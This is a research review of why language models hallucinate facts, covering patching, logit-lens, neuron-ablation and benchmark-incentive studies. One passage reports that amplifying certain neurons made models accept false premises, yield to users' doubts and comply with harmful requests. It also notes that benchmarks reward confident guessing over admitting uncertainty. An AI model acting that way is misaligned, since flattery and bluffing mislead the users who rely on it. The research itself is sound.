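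A retrieval error also doesn't mean that the knowledge is missing. If early attention heads fail to merge "Jack" with "London", the MLP layers will look up London the city, and "San Francisco" may never appear. The rule would count this as a failure of the MLP layers, although the fault was in attention. Che and Li's experiment with rare aliases shows that a model can fail to retrieve a fact it has learned just because the name is unusual.

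### Testing the split by patching

Yu and colleagues then used activation patching to test whether the components they blamed really affect the errors:

1. They ran the original question and measured how strongly the model favoured the wrong answer $o'$ over the right answer $o$, using $y = \log\frac{p(o')}{p(o)}$.
2. They added random noise to the subject's tokens and kept the noise that made the model favour the right answer.
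3. They ran the noisy question again with one internal state copied from the original run, and measured how $y$ changed.

For retrieval errors, the MLP outputs with the most effect were in the lower layers. For selection errors, the attention outputs with the most effect were in the upper layers, just before the answer. This supports the split between retrieval and selection errors, since the logit lens used to sort them doesn't involve any intervention.

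However, they patched only MLP outputs at the subject and attention outputs at the end of the prompt, so the test couldn't detect a failure by early attention heads to merge the tokens of the subject's name. They also patched whole attention layers, so the test doesn't identify individual heads. The condition stated in step 2, $y < 1$, may be a slip, because it would allow the wrong answer to be up to 2.7 times as likely as the right one. Favouring the right answer requires $y < 0$.

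Noise made the models favour the right answer in 55% of attempts for selection errors but only 14% for retrieval errors. Yu and colleagues suggest that a model making a selection error is only one step from the right answer. Noise may instead blur the name, so that the model falls back on a common answer, which is sometimes correct. This would produce the same difference between the two error types if common answers are also more likely to pass the 1% test.

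### What the repair shows

The researchers also built a repair, which trains the model further on questions it got wrong. It adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\ell \in \text{MLP}} \log p_{\ell}(o) \;-\; \sum_{\ell \in \text{attention}} \log \frac{p_{\ell}(o)}{p_{\ell}(o')}$$

Here $p_\ell$ is the probability obtained by applying the logit lens to the output of layer $\ell$. The first sum rewards selected MLP layers for promoting the right answer, and the second rewards selected attention layers for favouring the right answer over the wrong one.

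When GPT-4 reworded questions from Google searches that the models had originally answered incorrectly, the repaired models answered 44% to 48% of them correctly, compared with 34% to 42% for models given ordinary fine-tuning. The repaired models also kept 89% to 96% of their originally correct answers.

The repair is useful, but it is poor evidence about what causes the errors. The training supplied the right answers and the test paraphrased the same questions, so the method could work just as well on facts the models had never learned. A more informative experiment would train only the attention layers, using questions about one set of people, and test whether the model then retrieves facts about other people that it had previously failed to select.

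### Are a few neurons responsible?

A rival account puts the cause in the MLP layers. Each MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, and its output is the sum of their contributions. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, report that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict many hallucinations. They found these neurons in four steps:

1. Ask a model each trivia question ten times, and keep 1,000 questions that it always gets right and 1,000 that it always gets wrong.
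2. Measure each neuron's share of its layer's output, by dividing the length of the neuron's contribution by the length of the layer's total output.
3. Average the shares over the words of the answer, and separately over the other words.
4. Train a logistic regression that sets most coefficients to zero, and keep the neurons that predict a wrong answer.

The method worked on six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. In Gemma 3 27B, the selected neurons predicted errors on trivia questions with 83.6% accuracy, compared with 65.2% for the same number of random neurons. They also predicted errors on biomedical questions and, in most models, on questions about things that don't exist. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on questions about nonexistent things was only 43.1%.

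The best evidence that the neurons affect behaviour comes from changing their strength. When Gao and colleagues amplified them, models generally became more likely to accept false premises (such as the idea that cats have feathers), follow misleading text, give in to a user's doubts and comply with harmful requests. Weakening the neurons generally had the opposite effect. The researchers conclude that the neurons represent "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they ask for even when that conflicts with the truth.

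This account could explain why a model answers as if a false detail were true, but it doesn't rule out a role for attention, because MLP layers get much of their information from attention heads. The measurements also come from the words of the answer. The model generates even the first of these words before processing it as input, so some neurons may be responding to a wrong answer instead of causing it.

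In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. The neurons they found again predicted hallucinations, with AUROC scores in Gemma of 0.81 on trivia, 0.97 on biomedical questions, and only 0.63 on questions from a search engine. But the selection of neurons seems somewhat arbitrary. Of the 22 they examined in Gemma, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons the method had not selected, and no neuron was selected for all three datasets.

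Switching off the selected neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%. Cavus and colleagues take this to confirm a causal effect, because the drop was statistically significant and switching off random neurons from the same layers left accuracy at 48.2%. But if the selected neurons caused factual errors, switching them off should have raised accuracy. The result suggests that they also help with correct answers. It isn't a full test of the original account, because the study used a stricter method that selected fewer neurons, and it did not test compliance.

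### Do models hallucinate because guessing pays?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training makes some errors unavoidable in a base model and that scoring then rewards models for guessing. The argument doesn't depend on attention or even on transformers.

The first part compares writing a true statement with recognising one. Suppose we show a model an equal mix of true statements and random errors, and call a statement true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The model's rate of errors when it writes must then satisfy

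$$\text{writing errors} \ge 2 \times \text{recognition errors} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and $\delta$ measures how badly the model's probabilities match the training text. Each birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the middle term is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining also keeps $\delta$ small. A model that can't recognise the right birthdays will therefore write many wrong ones.

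"Why Language Models Hallucinate" shows that, for facts with no pattern behind them, the error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This is the strongest general argument that missing knowledge causes hallucinations.

The second part explains why models keep guessing after further training. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give each answer full credit or none, and give no credit for "I don't know". If a model is 60% sure of an answer, guessing has an expected score of 0.6 points, while declining scores 0. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. With $t = 0.9$, the penalty is 9 points, and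 the same guess has an expected score of $0.6 - 0.4 \times 9 = -3$.

The incentive and attention accounts can both be true because they mostly answer different questions. Incentives can explain why a model names a birthplace instead of declining to answer, while misdirected attention could explain why it names England in particular. Incentives don't explain why a model would get a well-documented fact wrong, since the scoring also rewards correct answers. Jack London was a famous writer, so his birthplace is unlikely to appear only once in the training data.

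Kalai and colleagues allow that faults in a model's design can cause errors. One of their examples is an old kind of model that predicts each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of", it can't tell whether to continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because "She" is too far back. Transformers can access the earlier word, but they could make much the same error if their attention heads fail to carry its information forward.

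### Do attention weights explain an answer?

Attention could cause errors even if attention weights were poor explanations of them. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights often did not correlate with how sensitive the output was to each word, which is another measure of a word's importance. They also found very different weights that led to the same prediction. If several patterns of attention produce the same answer, an unusual pattern beside a wrong answer may be unrelated to the error.

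A reply called "Attention is not not Explanation" disputed how much this proved. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the reply found the artificial weights performed less reliably than the learned ones. The dispute mostly concerned small classifiers with a single attention mechanism, according to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), so neither side's results transfer directly to a transformer with hundreds of heads. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side.

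This is a problem if we want to use methods such as SAT Probe to explain errors as well as predict them. It matters less when researchers change attention and see the answer change, as Cheng and colleagues did by blocking attention to an irrelevant sentence.

### Other components can hide the effect of an ablation

Ablation can understate a layer's importance because later layers may compensate for its loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) switched off one attention layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter model as it recalled facts. A later attention layer often increased its support for the answer, and some late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score, lowered it less. These effects were strongest when a middle layer was switched off, restoring about 70% of the lost logit.

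In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found that the same thing happens with single heads on ordinary text. They measured compensation as the actual change in the right token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and switching it off lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for 0.3. The amount varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

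*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". One backup head raised the correct name's lead over the other name by only 0.07 in the intact model, but by 0.21 after the researchers ablated the main heads for the task. A search that ablated only the backup head could easily miss it.

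Compensation may be weaker in larger models. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used the same task with six Pythia models and compared them when the removed heads had contributed 0.5 logits. Other components more than made up the loss in the 410-million-parameter model, but about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits was not recovered in the 12-billion-parameter model. One reason is that the small model has strong heads that normally reduce the leading name's score, and they reduce it less when that score falls. If this holds for factual questions, ablations in small models are especially likely to understate what a head does.

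Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and argue that most compensation isn't a response to damage at all. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, found the neurons that carried most of the verdict, and varied the strength of their signal. Within the normal range, the effect of a later component on the verdict was close to a straight line:

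$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda = 1$ is the normal signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal from the opposite statement. The slope $\gamma$ was reliably different from zero for 68 of 81 components, and negative for 52 of them. These 52 counteract the main signal even in the intact model, so they counteract it less when a researcher weakens it.

On this account, ablating a component by setting it to zero or to its average is a crude test because it removes a different amount of signal on each prompt, whereas exchanging states between two matched prompts changes the signal by a known amount. If ablating a head doesn't remove an error, the head may still have helped cause it.

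### An ablation can help without fixing the fault

What if the ablation does correct the error? That shows the head affects the answer, but not that the head was faulty.

Part of the improvement can come from the model's final rescaling step. This step divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that depends on its length. When Rushing and Nanda removed a head, the factor usually shrank to a smaller value $S'$, which enlarged everything that remained. In the simple case where no other component reacts,

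$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{head}$$

Suppose the right answer has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.2 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head then raises the logit by $0.30 - 0.204$, or about 0.1, even though the head's contribution was positive. Rescaling multiplies all the logits by the same number, so rescaling alone can't change which answer comes first. Experiments that count changed answers are therefore safer than those that report only logits.

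A bigger problem is that a head can contribute to an error while doing its usual job. Imagine that the vector at "London" represents the city instead of the person, and that a late head raises the score of every country whenever a prompt asks about a birthplace. Switching off this head might change the answer from "England" to "San Francisco", even though the fault is in the vector at the name. FAITH may work in a similar way, if it corrects answers by garbling the false year. To find the fault, a researcher needs to compare the head's behaviour on matched prompts that the model gets right and wrong.

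Researchers also tend to choose and test heads on similar prompts. Gupta and colleagues chose heads using 1,000 prompts and tested them on 2,000 others, which guards against lucky choices, but both sets involved the same task. Heads found on one kind of question may work less well on another, as false premise heads did in Llama 2 13B. Removing heads can also over-correct, as it did for distracting words, and the signal that predicts errors seems to be spread over many heads. A short list of "hallucination heads" is therefore likely to be incomplete and partly specific to the test.

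### Evidence from frontier models

For larger commercial models, the best evidence comes from their answers. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, had learned 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and whether they could recall them.

A model counted as having learned a fact if, given the Wikipedia text up to just before the answer, it could either continue the text correctly or answer a question about the fact. To count as knowing the fact, the model had to answer four questions without the passage, two of them in reverse. For the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, the model had to name the club when asked about the band and the band when asked about the club.

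GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had learned 95% to 98% of the facts by this standard, but they failed to recall 26% to 34% of them without reasoning first, and 11% to 12% with reasoning. The main problem with rare facts was recall. Gemini 3 Pro had learned 94.5% of facts from the least-viewed pages and 99.5% from the most-viewed, but it could directly recall only 63.3% of the rare facts it had learned, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

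Some of the gap comes from the definitions, since passing one of two tests is easier than passing four out of four. Reverse questions are also harder. But even when the questions weren't reversed, GPT-5 directly recalled only 82.9% of the facts it had learned. This is good evidence that missing knowledge isn't the main cause of frontier models' errors on facts like these. It may still be the main cause for obscure facts that aren't on Wikipedia.

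Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had learned but could not recall directly, and only 5% to 20% of those they apparently had not learned. Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps models find stored facts. Their tests don't show why recall failed, because a failure to merge a name, a failure to select the right attribute and a problem in the MLP layers would all look the same in the model's answers. The study also predates the most capable models of late 2026.

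### An experiment that could separate the causes

Suppose an open model completes "Jack London was born in" with "England". Three tests could help find out why:

1. **Does the model know the fact?** Ask where the author of *The Call of the Wild* was born, without giving his name. Use several wordings, including a biographical passage that stops just before the birthplace.
2. **Did it merge the name correctly?** Copy the vector at "London" from a longer prompt that identifies the writer before his name and gets the right answer. If this corrects the error, copy only the early attention outputs at "London" instead, to see whether attention or the MLP lookup was to blame.
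3. **Did later heads fail to select the birthplace?** Take a similar prompt about another writer, such as Jack Kerouac, that the model completes correctly. Copy only the late heads' attention weights from that prompt, so that they read from the same places but find London's information there.

Two details prevent the copied states from giving away the answer. In the second test, "was born in" must come after the name in both prompts, so that the vector at "London" can't contain a response to those words. In the third test, the copied weights come from a prompt about someone born in Lowell, so if the answer changes to San Francisco, that information must have come from the London prompt. Copying the heads' full outputs would not work, because they could contain "Lowell". The two names also need the same number of tokens, so Kerouac may not be the best choice for every model.

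The three causes predict different results:

| Cause | Answer without the name | After copying the vector at "London" | After copying attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty merging | San Francisco | San Francisco | Still wrong |
| Faulty selection | San Francisco | Still wrong | San Francisco |
| Missing knowledge | Wrong | Still wrong | Still wrong |

Real errors may be harder to classify. For instance, a stronger vector at the name could make up for weak selection, so the researcher should also copy the vector partially, in graded steps, as Ahmad and colleagues varied their signal. If a small change at the name corrects the error, but only a drastic change to the attention weights does the same, the fault is more likely at the name.

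The experiment would need many people whose names contain a place, such as the songwriter Irving Berlin, who was born in the Russian Empire. The researcher would use some of these people to choose which layers and heads to change, then test the changes on the others. The changes should leave correct answers unchanged, and changing random heads should have little effect. Comparing these people with equally famous ones whose names don't contain a place would show whether the place name matters.

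Even then, the first test can't prove that the knowledge is missing, because another wording might still get the model to state the fact. The other two tests require access to the model's internal states, which only the developer has for most frontier models.
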